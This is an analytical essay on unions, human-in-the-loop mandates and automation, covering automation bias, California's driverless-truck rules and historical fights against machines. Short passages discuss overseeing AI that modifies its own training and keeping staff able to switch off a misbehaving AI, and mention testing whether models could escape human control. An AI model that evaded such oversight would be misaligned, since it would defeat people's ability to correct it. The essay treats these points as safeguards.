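A mandate can preserve a job even if the person in it does very little. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) found that over two months in 2022, doctors at the health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims that the company's software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payments. A licensed doctor had signed every denial, so a rule requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing.

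Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for themselves, adds to the problem of time pressure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3 percent. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it 65 percent of the time, even though reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

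Experts as well as students defer to machines. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

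A second person may not help much either. Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. Neither training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify information made a difference. The experiment doesn't count against the unions' other arguments for crews, such as sharing the workload and having someone who can take over in an emergency.

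In a follow-up experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, however, people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to account for their performance. Holding reviewers responsible might therefore make them more careful, but it could also make them scapegoats. For example, a hospital that buys a bad system could blame the nurse who failed to overrule it.

The nurses' unions tried to deal with this in another 2026 bill, the California Legislature's *AB 2575*. It would have protected health workers from retaliation for overriding AI, and stopped AI developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a worker should have caught the error. It would probably have done more than AB 1979 to ensure that workers use their own judgment, because a nurse who expects punishment for disagreeing with the software will tend to agree with it. The bill is missing from the labor federation's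 list of new laws, so Newsom seems not to have signed it.

Deferring to a machine is often sensible. The radiologists' AI was wrong far more often than a good commercial system would be. If software is right 99.9 percent of the time, a tired reviewer who overrules it will usually be mistaken. As AI improves, reviewers will catch fewer errors for the same wages, and employers will have a stronger case for abolishing the job. Unions that defend mandates only on safety grounds could eventually lose the argument for keeping them.

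### What this does for catastrophic risk

Human-in-the-loop mandates have some value for people worried about losing control of AI. A hospital that still has experienced nurses can keep working if it has to switch off a hacked or misbehaving AI system, while one that let its nurses go years earlier might have to leave the system running. The same applies to railroads and government offices. Mandates also keep people necessary, which matters if Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment.

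By that argument, mandates would be most valuable in government. AFSCME resolved in August to oppose AI making "rights-determining decisions", such as who is eligible for public services. Officials who carry out such decisions can refuse an unlawful order, whereas software would probably execute it.

None of the laws described here covers research inside AI companies. SB 947 would require OpenAI to have a person check a software-driven decision to fire an engineer, but it would not require anyone to check what a model does while it helps to train its successor. Legislators have treated the two subjects separately. Johnson reports that Newsom also signed two bills in September to increase monitoring of AI models, and *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* suggests that McNerney wrote one of them. If so, one senator has worked on both subjects, which is encouraging for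 an alliance, although he needed separate bills to do it.

A mandate written for AI research could require a researcher to approve each change that a model proposes to its own training process. But the evidence on automation bias suggests that approval alone would be a poor safeguard. The researcher would also need time to understand the change, protection for saying no, and perhaps planted errors to test whether they were checking. These requirements would slow AI research considerably, so developers would fight them much harder than they fought SB 947.

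### What evidence would settle it

Nobody can yet measure how much California's new mandates slow AI, because the main ones don't take effect until 2027. AB 1609 will offer the best natural experiment. It covers only customers with California addresses, so researchers could compare how many human agents a company uses per 1,000 queries from California and from other states. They could also compare companies just above and just below the $500 million threshold. If staffing barely differs, the mandate isn't protecting jobs. The layoff reports and state study required by SB 951 should also help, although employers may not be candid about why they cut jobs.

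The useful figures for judging laws that reserve decisions for people are how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. Employers' systems probably already record both, but SB 947 does not require employers to publish either.

It would be harder to show that laws requiring a human in charge slow frontier AI development. Researchers would need AI developers' revenue by industry to see whether sales grow more slowly where such a law applies. They would then have to check whether the developers spent less on training as a result or sold more to other industries instead.

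## Can the Teamsters keep drivers in trucks?

Since 2023, the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, the main union for American truck drivers, has sought a California law requiring a person aboard every self-driving truck. Like the federal rule on train crews, such a law would remove almost all of the wage savings from automation. The legislature has passed such a bill twice, and Governor Newsom vetoed it both times.

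AB 316 would have required a human safety operator in any self-driving vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more, which includes large delivery trucks as well as semis. It would also have given manufacturers 10 days to report a collision that caused death, injury or property damage, according to La, in *Regulate driverless trucks*. More than 100 Teamsters joined Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry when she announced the bill in January 2023. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Semis at Center of California Regulatory Conflict* reported that the labor leaders at the event talked largely about public safety, an argument that seemed "tailored to appeal to the driving public". The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reported that the bill passed with 105 legislators in favor, six against and nine not voting. Newsom called it unnecessary because the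 state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had the power to regulate these trucks. The self-driving industry called the bill a ban, which Aguiar-Curry said was a "disheartening mischaracterization".

She tried again in 2024 with AB 2286, which the state senate approved by 31 votes to 3, according to Land Line, a truckers' magazine. By then Newsom could point to draft regulations, and in his veto message (California Air Resources Board, 2024) he praised them for keeping heavy driverless trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour. The bill had passed with enough votes to override him, but California's legislature hasn't overridden a governor in more than 40 years. Aguiar-Curry's third attempt, AB 33, had not become law when the DMV finished its own rules in April 2026.

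The union has had similar trouble elsewhere. Colorado's legislature passed an operator bill in 2025, but Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Kentucky's Republican legislature legalized driverless vehicles in 2024 but required a human driver in trucks over 62,000 pounds until the end of July 2026. In Boston, the Teamsters supported a proposed city ordinance to require a human operator in self-driving cars. Cities in California have less power to do this because the state issues the permits. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transportation officials in San Diego want this to change, after a ban on Waymo's robotaxis on California freeways and an incident at a trolley station.

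### The rules of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV ended its ban on heavy self-driving vehicles. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Heavy trucks must cover 500,000 miles at each testing stage. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe.

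Driverless trucks still can't carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household goods, according to a legislative background paper, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). They must also mostly stay off streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, a much looser rule than the 50-mile-per-hour minimum in the draft that Newsom had praised.

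FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* says the rules set a high bar. The mileage may not be much of an obstacle, though, because only 100,000 miles at each stage must be driven in California. Ten trucks each driving 500 miles a day would cover that in 20 days. For a company that already tests heavily in Texas, preparing the safety case and waiting for the DMV to review it could easily take longer.

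Safety campaigners would welcome rules like these for frontier AI. SB 53 requires no permit, sets no minimum amount of testing and gives California no power to keep a model off the market, whereas the DMV can refuse a permit, shrink a company's fleet or order a human back into the vehicle. The Teamsters are asking a court to throw these rules out. That makes sense for the union, because the rules replaced a ban, but it shows that a union campaigning on safety may have little interest in testing that ends with the vehicles on the road.

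### What the lawsuit argues

Teamsters California, which represents about 250,000 people in several industries, sued the DMV and other state agencies in Alameda County on August 5, 2026. Its main claim is that the DMV used a shortcut for minor rules to avoid the detailed economic assessment that California agencies must carry out for any regulation with more than $50 million in costs or benefits in its first year (Teamsters, 2026). The union also says the DMV failed to consider the danger to other motorists.

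The California DMV put the cost of its autonomous truck rules at $5.8 million. The union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs, or almost $576 million with indirect ones, according to Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. Much of that seems to be money that truck companies would spend in California on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians, so the union's best legal argument is that the rules will attract a lot of investment. Job losses support its case less on this point, because few drivers would lose work in a first year of testing with people still aboard.

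Press reports disagree about how many jobs are at stake. The union's complaint says driverless trucks could "eventually wipe out the jobs of more than 200,000" semi drivers who work as employees in California. It adds that a "similarly large number" of self-employed drivers of smaller commercial vehicles "could also be impacted", as quoted in Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026). Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026) combines the two groups to get about 400,000 lost jobs, which is more than the union alleged. DiFeliciantonio's *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (2026) refers to hundreds of thousands of "union jobs", but the complaint's figure covers employed semi drivers across the state, and many of them can't be Teamsters if the union has only 250,000 members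 in all its industries. The right figure to use is 200,000, as the union's estimate of how many jobs could eventually be lost.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, concedes in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) that the procedural complaint may have merit. It objects that the union wants the rules repealed and hasn't asked for the missing study. That isn't quite right, since Riquelmy reports that the union also wants the court to declare the rules "major", which would require the study. The institute also points out that the Teamsters' founders drove horses and that the union survived the arrival of motor vehicles by retraining its members to drive them, but those vehicles still needed drivers.

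The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and the lawsuit has not stopped testing. Within days of the filing, the DMV gave the first self-driving truck permits to two companies, Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). If the union wins, the DMV could do the study and adopt the same rules again, so a victory might delay self-driving trucks by a year or two.

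The election could matter more. Driverless trucks became a "litmus test" for Democrats who wanted union support in the governor's race, according to *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Xavier Becerra wrote in March that "trucks still need drivers" and later promised to reverse the DMV's rules. He won in November (Trageser, 2026, *Xavier Becerra beats Trump-backed Steve Hilton in California governor's race*). A governor normally can't cancel a regulation just by announcing it, and the DMV took 20 months to turn its first draft of this one into the final version. But the department answers to the governor and could be very slow to approve the next round of permits.

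### What a human operator would cost

The industry had a point when it called AB 316 a ban. The American Transportation Research Institute, which trucking companies fund, put the average cost of running a truck in 2024 at $2.26 per mile, including about $1.00 for the driver's pay and benefits. Self-driving companies' long-run prices are uncertain, so the table uses an assumed 60 cents per mile for the system and its remote support staff.

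| Cost per mile | Ordinary truck | Driverless truck | Self-driving truck with operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or operator | $1.00 | none | $1.00 |
| Self-driving system | none | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Fuel, truck, repairs, insurance and other costs | $1.26 | $1.26 | $1.26 |
| Total | $2.26 | $1.86 | $2.86 |

A driverless truck that travels 100,000 miles a year costs its owner $40,000 a year less than an ordinary truck, but $60,000 more if it carries an operator.

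A driverless truck could also run for most of the day, while federal rules let a person drive for at most 11 hours before a long break. Payments on the truck and trailer came to about 39 cents per mile in 2024. Doubling the truck's miles could cut this by up to 20 cents, although the truck would wear out sooner. The savings with an operator aboard are much smaller. FleetOwner's *Newsom vetoes California's anti-autonomous truck bill* cites studies in which self-driving trucks were about 10 percent more efficient. If that means fuel efficiency, it would save about 5 cents per mile.

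Even if the self-driving system cost only 10 cents per mile, a truck with an operator would still cost $2.36 per mile, more than an ordinary truck. A driverless truck would cost $1.36 per mile.

But the mandate protects the job more than the wage. Suppose a trucking company could hire an operator for half a driver's pay because the work was easier. With a 60-cent system, the truck would cost $2.36, and the company would keep an ordinary driver. With a 40-cent system, the truck would cost $2.16, and the company would save money by replacing the driver with a lower-paid operator. Legislators could also let operators sleep while the truck drives itself, which would let it run all day with someone aboard. The Teamsters would need strong contracts as well as a law to prevent this.

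### Whether delay costs lives

The industry's strongest argument is about safety. It says driverless semis can save lives as well as ease a shortage of drivers, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026). If they can save lives, each year of delay results in deaths that could have been prevented.

There is good evidence that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers on similar roads. The company has an interest in that result, but it published the study in a peer-reviewed journal, and the difference is too large to dismiss. The Assembly's paper adds federal totals for driverless vehicles of all kinds. Companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, seven of them serious, and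 two deaths. These totals include crashes that other drivers caused, and they aren't much use without the number of miles driven.

Trucks are heavier than cars, take longer to stop and mostly travel on highways, where Waymo has much less experience. Moura (2026) told legislators in *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* that large trucks are a small fraction of vehicles but are involved in a "meaningful share" of fatal crashes.

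California's required tests are too short to show whether driverless trucks kill fewer people. Large trucks with human drivers are in very roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, an ordinary truck fleet would have about a one-in-60 chance of a fatal crash over the million miles of testing the DMV requires. A driverless fleet that completed the tests without killing anyone could still be several times more dangerous than an ordinary one. It would need to drive about 175 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer. Minor crashes and hard braking are much more common, so they can provide earlier evidence, and the DMV now collects data on both.

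Whether delaying driverless trucks would save lives depends on numbers nobody has yet. Suppose truck crashes kill 400 people a year in California, and driverless trucks would do a tenth of the truck driving with half as many deaths per mile as human-driven trucks. A year's delay would then lead to about 20 more deaths. If driverless trucks instead had 20 percent more deaths per mile, the delay would prevent about eight. Halving deaths may be optimistic even for an excellent system, because many fatal truck crashes begin with a mistake by someone in a car.

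A person aboard could help in ways that crash rates don't measure. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. An 80,000-pound truck stuck in a freeway lane would be far worse, and a driver could move it. The case for having a driver aboard is weaker for sudden emergencies, since people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention.

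The Teamsters cite a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. A national poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobbying group, found that 85 percent of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks. But 61 percent said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles. The union's public support could shrink if the trucks build a good safety record, because its message to voters is mostly about danger.

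### Republican allies and catastrophic-risk bills

Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters' president since 2022, has worked harder than most union leaders to win over Republicans. In 2024 he spoke at the Republican National Convention, and the union declined to endorse anyone for president. He has also attacked Democrats. When California published its draft truck rules, he accused Newsom of enriching "the governor's friends in Big Tech", according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

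Teamsters president Sean O'Brien's most valuable ally is probably Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. Hawley said in 2025 that only humans should drive cars and trucks, and he has proposed a federal law requiring human operators. He also sponsored the Faster Labor Contracts Act, a Teamsters priority that would push employers to agree on a first contract soon after their workers form a union. The alliance gives the Teamsters a Republican sponsor for bills that would otherwise look Democratic, and it helps Hawley present himself as a defender of working people against technology companies.

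His party hasn't joined him. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to let driverless trucks operate across state lines under federal rules. Such a law could override state requirements for a human operator, so the Teamsters have their own reason to oppose federal pre-emption, as they did when Congress considered a ban on state AI laws.

Hawley also supports catastrophic-risk measures. In September 2025 he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing program before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The program would look for signs that a model could escape human control or help an enemy build weapons. The bill is much stricter than SB 53. It also lists serious harm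 to "healthy labor markets" among the incidents the program should study, which gives unions at least a small reason to support it.

The Teamsters do not appear to have campaigned for it. They also weren't among the registered supporters of California's two frontier safety bills, though they supported the No Robo Bosses Act. Hawley probably came to both causes through his distrust of large technology companies, and there is little sign that the Teamsters persuaded him to worry about rogue AI. His friendship with the union could still help safety campaigners indirectly, because a Republican with union support can risk annoying the industry's donors.

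A politician's position on driverless trucks seems to be a poor guide to their position on frontier models. In California, Newsom vetoed both truck bills but signed SB 53. Becerra promised to reverse the truck rules, yet in September he wouldn't commit to AI safety guidelines that Newsom had just laid out, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Becerra did agree that AI safety was important, and as a candidate he may have had other reasons to avoid endorsing someone else's plan.

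Requiring human drivers in trucks wouldn't do much to slow frontier AI either. The companies that would lose money are self-driving truck specialists like Aurora and Kodiak, and OpenAI's revenue hardly depends on freight.

### What the campaign has delayed

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. It soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks, though the system still did the driving. Aurora has since shown that it can complete a 1,000-mile driverless run. Kodiak has run driverless trucks on private roads in the oil fields of West Texas, where there is little traffic.

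California looks very unlikely to have a commercial driverless service before 2027, which would put it at least a year and a half behind Texas. The Teamsters are partly responsible for the delay. DiFeliciantonio attributes the old ban partly to unions' objections about lost jobs, and two lopsided votes in the legislature probably gave the DMV less reason to hurry. But neither bill became law, and the department might have spent years on its rules anyway. It held public sessions throughout 2023 and into 2024 before it produced a draft, according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*.

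The delay kept the trucks out of California but didn't stop companies from developing them. FleetOwner reported in 2023 that Kodiak and Waymo had moved most of their testing to Texas. If Becerra restores the ban, a driverless truck from Texas could still carry a trailer across Arizona to a human driver near the California border. Drivers who work within California would keep their jobs, but those who haul freight across the Southwest would lose most of the trip to driverless trucks.

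## What did earlier union fights against automation achieve?

The fight over driverless trucks is unfinished, but most older fights against new machines are over. They go back to at least 1675, when London silk weavers spent four days breaking and burning looms. Workers rarely stopped a machine for good, but they sometimes delayed it for a decade or more, and sometimes won good terms for accepting it.

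### Machine breaking in England

The Luddites were English textile workers who attacked machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a fictional General Ludd. The first of them were mostly bargaining over pay, though people remember them as enemies of technology. The knitters around Nottingham worked on stocking frames, a type of machine already two centuries old. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes how some of them removed wires from the frames in early 1811 and left them in local churches as "hostages" until employers agreed to fair prices. When that failed, a crowd destroyed about 60 frames in one night. Two weeks later a public meeting resolved to restore the old rates.

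The cloth finishers of Yorkshire wanted to get rid of the shearing frame, a machine that did their skilled work. In the spring of 1812, their attacks put most of the frames around Leeds out of action within a fortnight, except in the largest mills. According to Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952), the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, far more than Wellington took to Spain and Portugal in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Organized machine breaking in the cloth trades soon ended, and the mills kept mechanizing.

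Other textile workers had delayed machines locally. Protests in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of wide use in Somerset until the late 1780s. In Lancashire, resistance to the first jennies was brief because the cotton industry was growing fast enough to employ the people the machines displaced. But keeping machines out could leave a region unable to compete. Hobsbawm writes that fear of the weavers supposedly kept machines out of Norwich. According to Griffin, competition from mechanized Yorkshire had put the cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia, the region around Norwich, almost completely out of work by 1816.

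Farm laborers had more success against the threshing machine. Threshing by hand, which meant beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began breaking the machines, and the attacks spread across southern and eastern England. They became known as the Swing riots, after the name signed on threatening letters. Rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of the year.

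In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate the machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent of those without. That comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where laborers were already angry, so the economists also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter soils had been no more riotous before the machines spread, but in 1830 they had both more machines and more riots.

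Each extra machine caused more than six riots by this method, compared with about 0.4 in the simple regression. Part of that gap exists because most machines were never advertised and so are missing from the records. The gap is still too wide to rely on the exact figure, though the direction of the effect is convincing. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong near manufacturing towns, presumably because displaced laborers could find other work there.

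After the riots, courts sent 644 people to prison and 505 to a penal colony in Australia, and 19 were hanged. The laborers' wage gains soon disappeared. But Griffin reports that in many districts threshing machines did not come back into general use until the start of the 1840s, and Hobsbawm thinks this wrecking was probably "the most effective of all".

Hobsbawm also doubts how much credit the laborers deserve. Some farmers left their machines out for the crowd to destroy, and many magistrates advised farmers to stop using them. A farmer who dismissed his threshing workers often had to help support them through local poor-relief taxes, so the machine saved him less than it seemed to. Delay was easier to win because many employers didn't much want the machines.

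### The longshore buy-out of 1960

West Coast dockworkers had much more power than the farm laborers, and they sold their control over how the work was done. By the late 1950s their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had built up rules that limited the size of crane loads and set the size of work gangs. Some rules made the men handle the same cargo twice. The union's 1960 contract with employers, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*, removed most of these rules. Employers could bring in labor-saving machines and no longer had to hire "unnecessary men".

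In return the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside. The total was $29 million, or over $300 million in today's money. About $3 million a year went to early retirement, cash payments and death benefits, which the union called the men's "share of the machine". The other $2 million a year paid for giving up the work rules and backed a guarantee of weekly pay, which covered hours lost to the new methods but not to a fall in trade.

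Only men who were fully registered when the union signed could benefit. Anyone who joined the docks later worked under the new rules without a share of the money. The fund also protected employers against strikes, because they could deduct up to $13,650 for each day the union stopped work in breach of the agreement. The union also promised that "health and safety will not be used as a gimmick".

The deal helped the older men, but it was better for the employers, who saved several times what they paid. Nobody had to use the wage guarantee, because trade with Asia and shipments to the Vietnam War kept the ports busy. By 1971, however, containers had taken over, and much of the packing had moved inland to workers outside the union. The ILWU went on strike for 134 days. Its demands included a full week's work or pay, more control over container work and an end to the mechanization fund.

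Employers kept the right to mechanize after the payments ended. In 2019, when the union was fighting driverless equipment at a Los Angeles terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) still cited the 1960 agreement as a landmark in the coast's history of accepting new technology.

### New York's printers

New York's newspaper printers held out longer before they made a deal. They set type on Linotypes, machines that cast lines of text in molten metal, and in the early 1960s computers were starting to make those machines obsolete. In December 1962 their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, went on strike. Pay and contract timing were major issues, but the publishers also wanted to set stock tables from computer-produced tape. The strike closed the city's papers for 114 days and helped put four of the seven out of business, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye*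 (2012).

Later in the decade the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer. Time's *Unions* reported that the union demanded half of the wage savings, and the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the machine. The Los Angeles Times, which had no unions, had rushed to install computers. The New York printers could keep the technology out of their own composing rooms, but they couldn't stop manufacturers from improving it for other customers.

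In May 1974, printers went on strike at the Daily News and discovered that automated typesetting let it print two million papers a day without them. Their leader, Bertram Powers, still won a settlement that July. It allowed the publishers to automate fully but guaranteed jobs to 1,785 printers and regular substitutes, 810 of them at the New York Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Time's *The Press* reports that members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41. The New York Times used Linotypes to set an issue for the last time in July 1978.

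It isn't clear why the publishers paid so much when one of them could already print without the union. They may have feared that pressmen and drivers would support a long strike, or thought the guarantees were cheap compared with decades of savings. The printers had delayed the change by more than ten years and then kept their jobs. The losers were newspaper staff whose employers had failed, young people who might have become printers, and the union itself, which had agreed to shrink.

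### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman shoveled coal and watched the boiler. Diesel locomotives had neither, but in 1937 the American railroads agreed with the firemen's union to put a fireman on nearly every one. The union argued that he served as a second lookout and could take over if the engineer fell ill.

The agreement did not slow the switch to diesels. They were so much cheaper to run, even with a fireman aboard, that they had replaced almost all steam locomotives by 1960. But the union did delay the loss of firemen's jobs. In 1962 a presidential commission found that freight and yard diesels didn't need firemen, and in August 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike. The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate up to 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. About 18,000 jobs were eliminated over the next two years.

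Job protection again depended on seniority. Firemen with at least ten years of service could generally stay, while those with less than two could lose their jobs with only severance pay. The dispute lasted until 1972, when the two sides agreed to let most of the remaining positions disappear as firemen retired or became engineers. Firemen therefore kept a largely obsolete job for 27 to 35 years, much longer than New York's printers held out. The government tolerated this for most of that time, but the firemen lost quickly once Congress acted against them.

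### The dockworkers' strike of 2024

On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike at 36 ports from Maine to Texas. The ILA is separate from the ILWU and has opposed automation more strongly. It had broken off contract talks that June over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that checked trucks in without using ILA workers.

The strike lasted three days, and President Biden refused to use his legal power to order the strikers back to work. The employers offered a raise of 62 percent over six years, and the two sides postponed the question of automation until January. In December President-elect Trump met the union's leaders and said that automation saved too little money to justify the harm to American workers. Members approved the final contract in February 2025 with nearly 99 percent of the vote. It runs until September 2030 and keeps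 the earlier ban on fully automated equipment. Employers can add semi-automated cranes but have to hire at least one more dockworker for each.

No terminal in the ILA's ports has become fully automated, more than 30 years after Rotterdam opened an automated terminal in 1993, and the union's members have kept their jobs and very high wages. Shippers and consumers bear the cost, but it may be modest. In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey found that automated ports had cut their operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but had become 7 to 15 percent less productive. As with the threshing machine, employers gave up something they did not badly want. If the cranes improve, the same clause would be much more expensive in 2030.

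### Whether unions usually slow new technology

These fights are famous because they were large, so they could lead readers to overestimate how often unions resist automation. Economists have studied more ordinary workplaces, and their results differ by country.

American unions seem to discourage innovation. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (Bradley, Kim and Tian, 2017) compared companies whose workers had narrowly voted for a union with companies whose workers had narrowly voted against one. Such close votes are decided nearly by luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Three years later, the companies with unions were producing 8.7 percent fewer patents, and their patents received 12.5 percent fewer citations. But patents measure invention, and a company that invents less can still automate by buying robots.

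The usual explanation is what economists call hold-up. A company that pays for a machine can't get its money back if the union then demands a share of the savings, so it may not buy the machine. Dorothy Schiff's computer is almost a textbook example. If it had saved $200,000 a year in wages and cost $120,000 a year to own, it would have made her $80,000 a year, but once the union took half of the savings, it would have lost her $20,000 a year.

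*Unions and Innovation* (Menezes-Filho and Van Reenen, 2003) found that North American studies consistently linked unions to less research spending, while European studies, mostly British, generally did not. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with formal employee representation were more likely to use robots, even after accounting for differences such as size and industry. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have both representation and robots.

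German employees can elect works councils at their own workplace, and these councils have legal rights over many changes there. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, found that workplaces with a council had somewhat less digital technology on average, though the effect reversed where many employees did physically demanding jobs. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, have stronger causal evidence from a 1994 reform that let new German stock corporations leave workers off their boards, while older ones had to keep a third of the seats for them. The companies with worker directors built up more capital, such as buildings and machines, than those without.

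Institutions could explain much of this difference. Many German unions negotiate wages for a whole industry, so workers at one factory can't easily claim the savings from its new robot. Dismissing people is also harder in Germany, which encourages employers to retrain them and gives workers less reason to fear robots. High wages give employers another reason to automate. The International Federation of Robotics reported that German manufacturers had 429 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States.

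If American workers got the job security and the say in new technology that German workers have, they might well accept AI faster. Any campaigners who support stronger unions in the hope of slowing AI down could therefore be disappointed.

### The conditions for delay

The table compares the five cases, with the two English movements listed separately.

| Workers | Could employers get the work done elsewhere? | Government | Result |
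|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire cloth finishers, 1812 | Yes, in large guarded mills | Sent troops | Little lasting delay |
| Farm laborers, 1830 | Not easily | Harsh courts, but many sympathetic magistrates | About 10 years in many districts |
| West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | Not easily | Left it to the two sides | Accepted for $29 million |
| New York printers, 1962–1978 | Not easily, until machines could replace them | Mediated | More than 10 years, then job guarantees |
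| Railroad firemen, 1937–1972 | No | Tolerant until 1963 | Jobs lasted 27 to 35 years, diesels not delayed |
| East Coast dockworkers, 2024 | Not easily | Sympathetic | Ban on full automation until 2030 |

Workers' success depended most on whether they controlled a bottleneck. Cargo for New York has to cross a dock near New York, so a union that controls all the docks on a coast can refuse a machine without losing the work to a rival. The Norwich weavers had no such protection, because a merchant could buy cloth from Yorkshire. The printers had partial protection. Readers wanted a New York paper, but manufacturers could perfect the machines by selling them to non-union papers elsewhere.

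A safety argument helped the firemen for decades, until officials examined it and disagreed. Government support was even less secure. After tolerating the firemen under four presidents, the government turned against them within about two years. The ILA's current support also depends heavily on one president's opinion.

AI meets these conditions in some jobs, mostly those tied to a place, such as a truck route or a hospital bedside. Truckers and nurses also have a plausible safety argument, and unions can sometimes get laws passed in California. Hollywood's guilds control a different kind of bottleneck, because studios still want well-known actors and experienced writers.

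Most office workers don't control a bottleneck. The software that handles an insurance claim can run in any data center, and a copy costs almost nothing compared with a new port crane. If a union persuaded one insurer to keep its clerks, competitors with hardly any unionized staff could undercut that insurer. A safety argument is also harder to make for a clerk than for a pilot. The remaining option is government support, and a law would work only if it covered every employer in the market.

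The AI industry's bottlenecks are in chips, electricity and data centers. Construction workers are scarce enough to slow the building of data centers, and their unions have so far used that leverage to win more of the construction work for their members.

The longshore deal would be hard to copy for similar reasons. One association could pay on behalf of all the coast's employers, and one union could promise that the work would go ahead. The employers who might replace clerks with AI have no such association, and no union can promise them anything in return. A tax could raise the money without the unions' consent, but legislators could later cut the payments. The dockworkers also agreed to give up rules that cost the employers money every day, and most office workers have nothing comparable to offer.

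### What delay is worth to someone worried about catastrophe

In all of these cases, the technology kept improving elsewhere while unions delayed it in one industry. Typesetting computers got better while New York unions refused them, and port automation went ahead in Rotterdam while American dockworkers kept it out of their ports. A union that kept AI out of hospitals for ten years would do a great deal for its members, but developers would still train larger models for everyone else.

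The lost revenue would matter a little. If union contracts and laws cost an AI company 5 percent of its sales, and those sales were doubling every year, the company would reach any given level of revenue about four weeks later. Losing a quarter of its sales would delay it by only five months. The delay would be longer if sales grew more slowly, but restrictions on a few industries clearly can't replace limits on frontier training.

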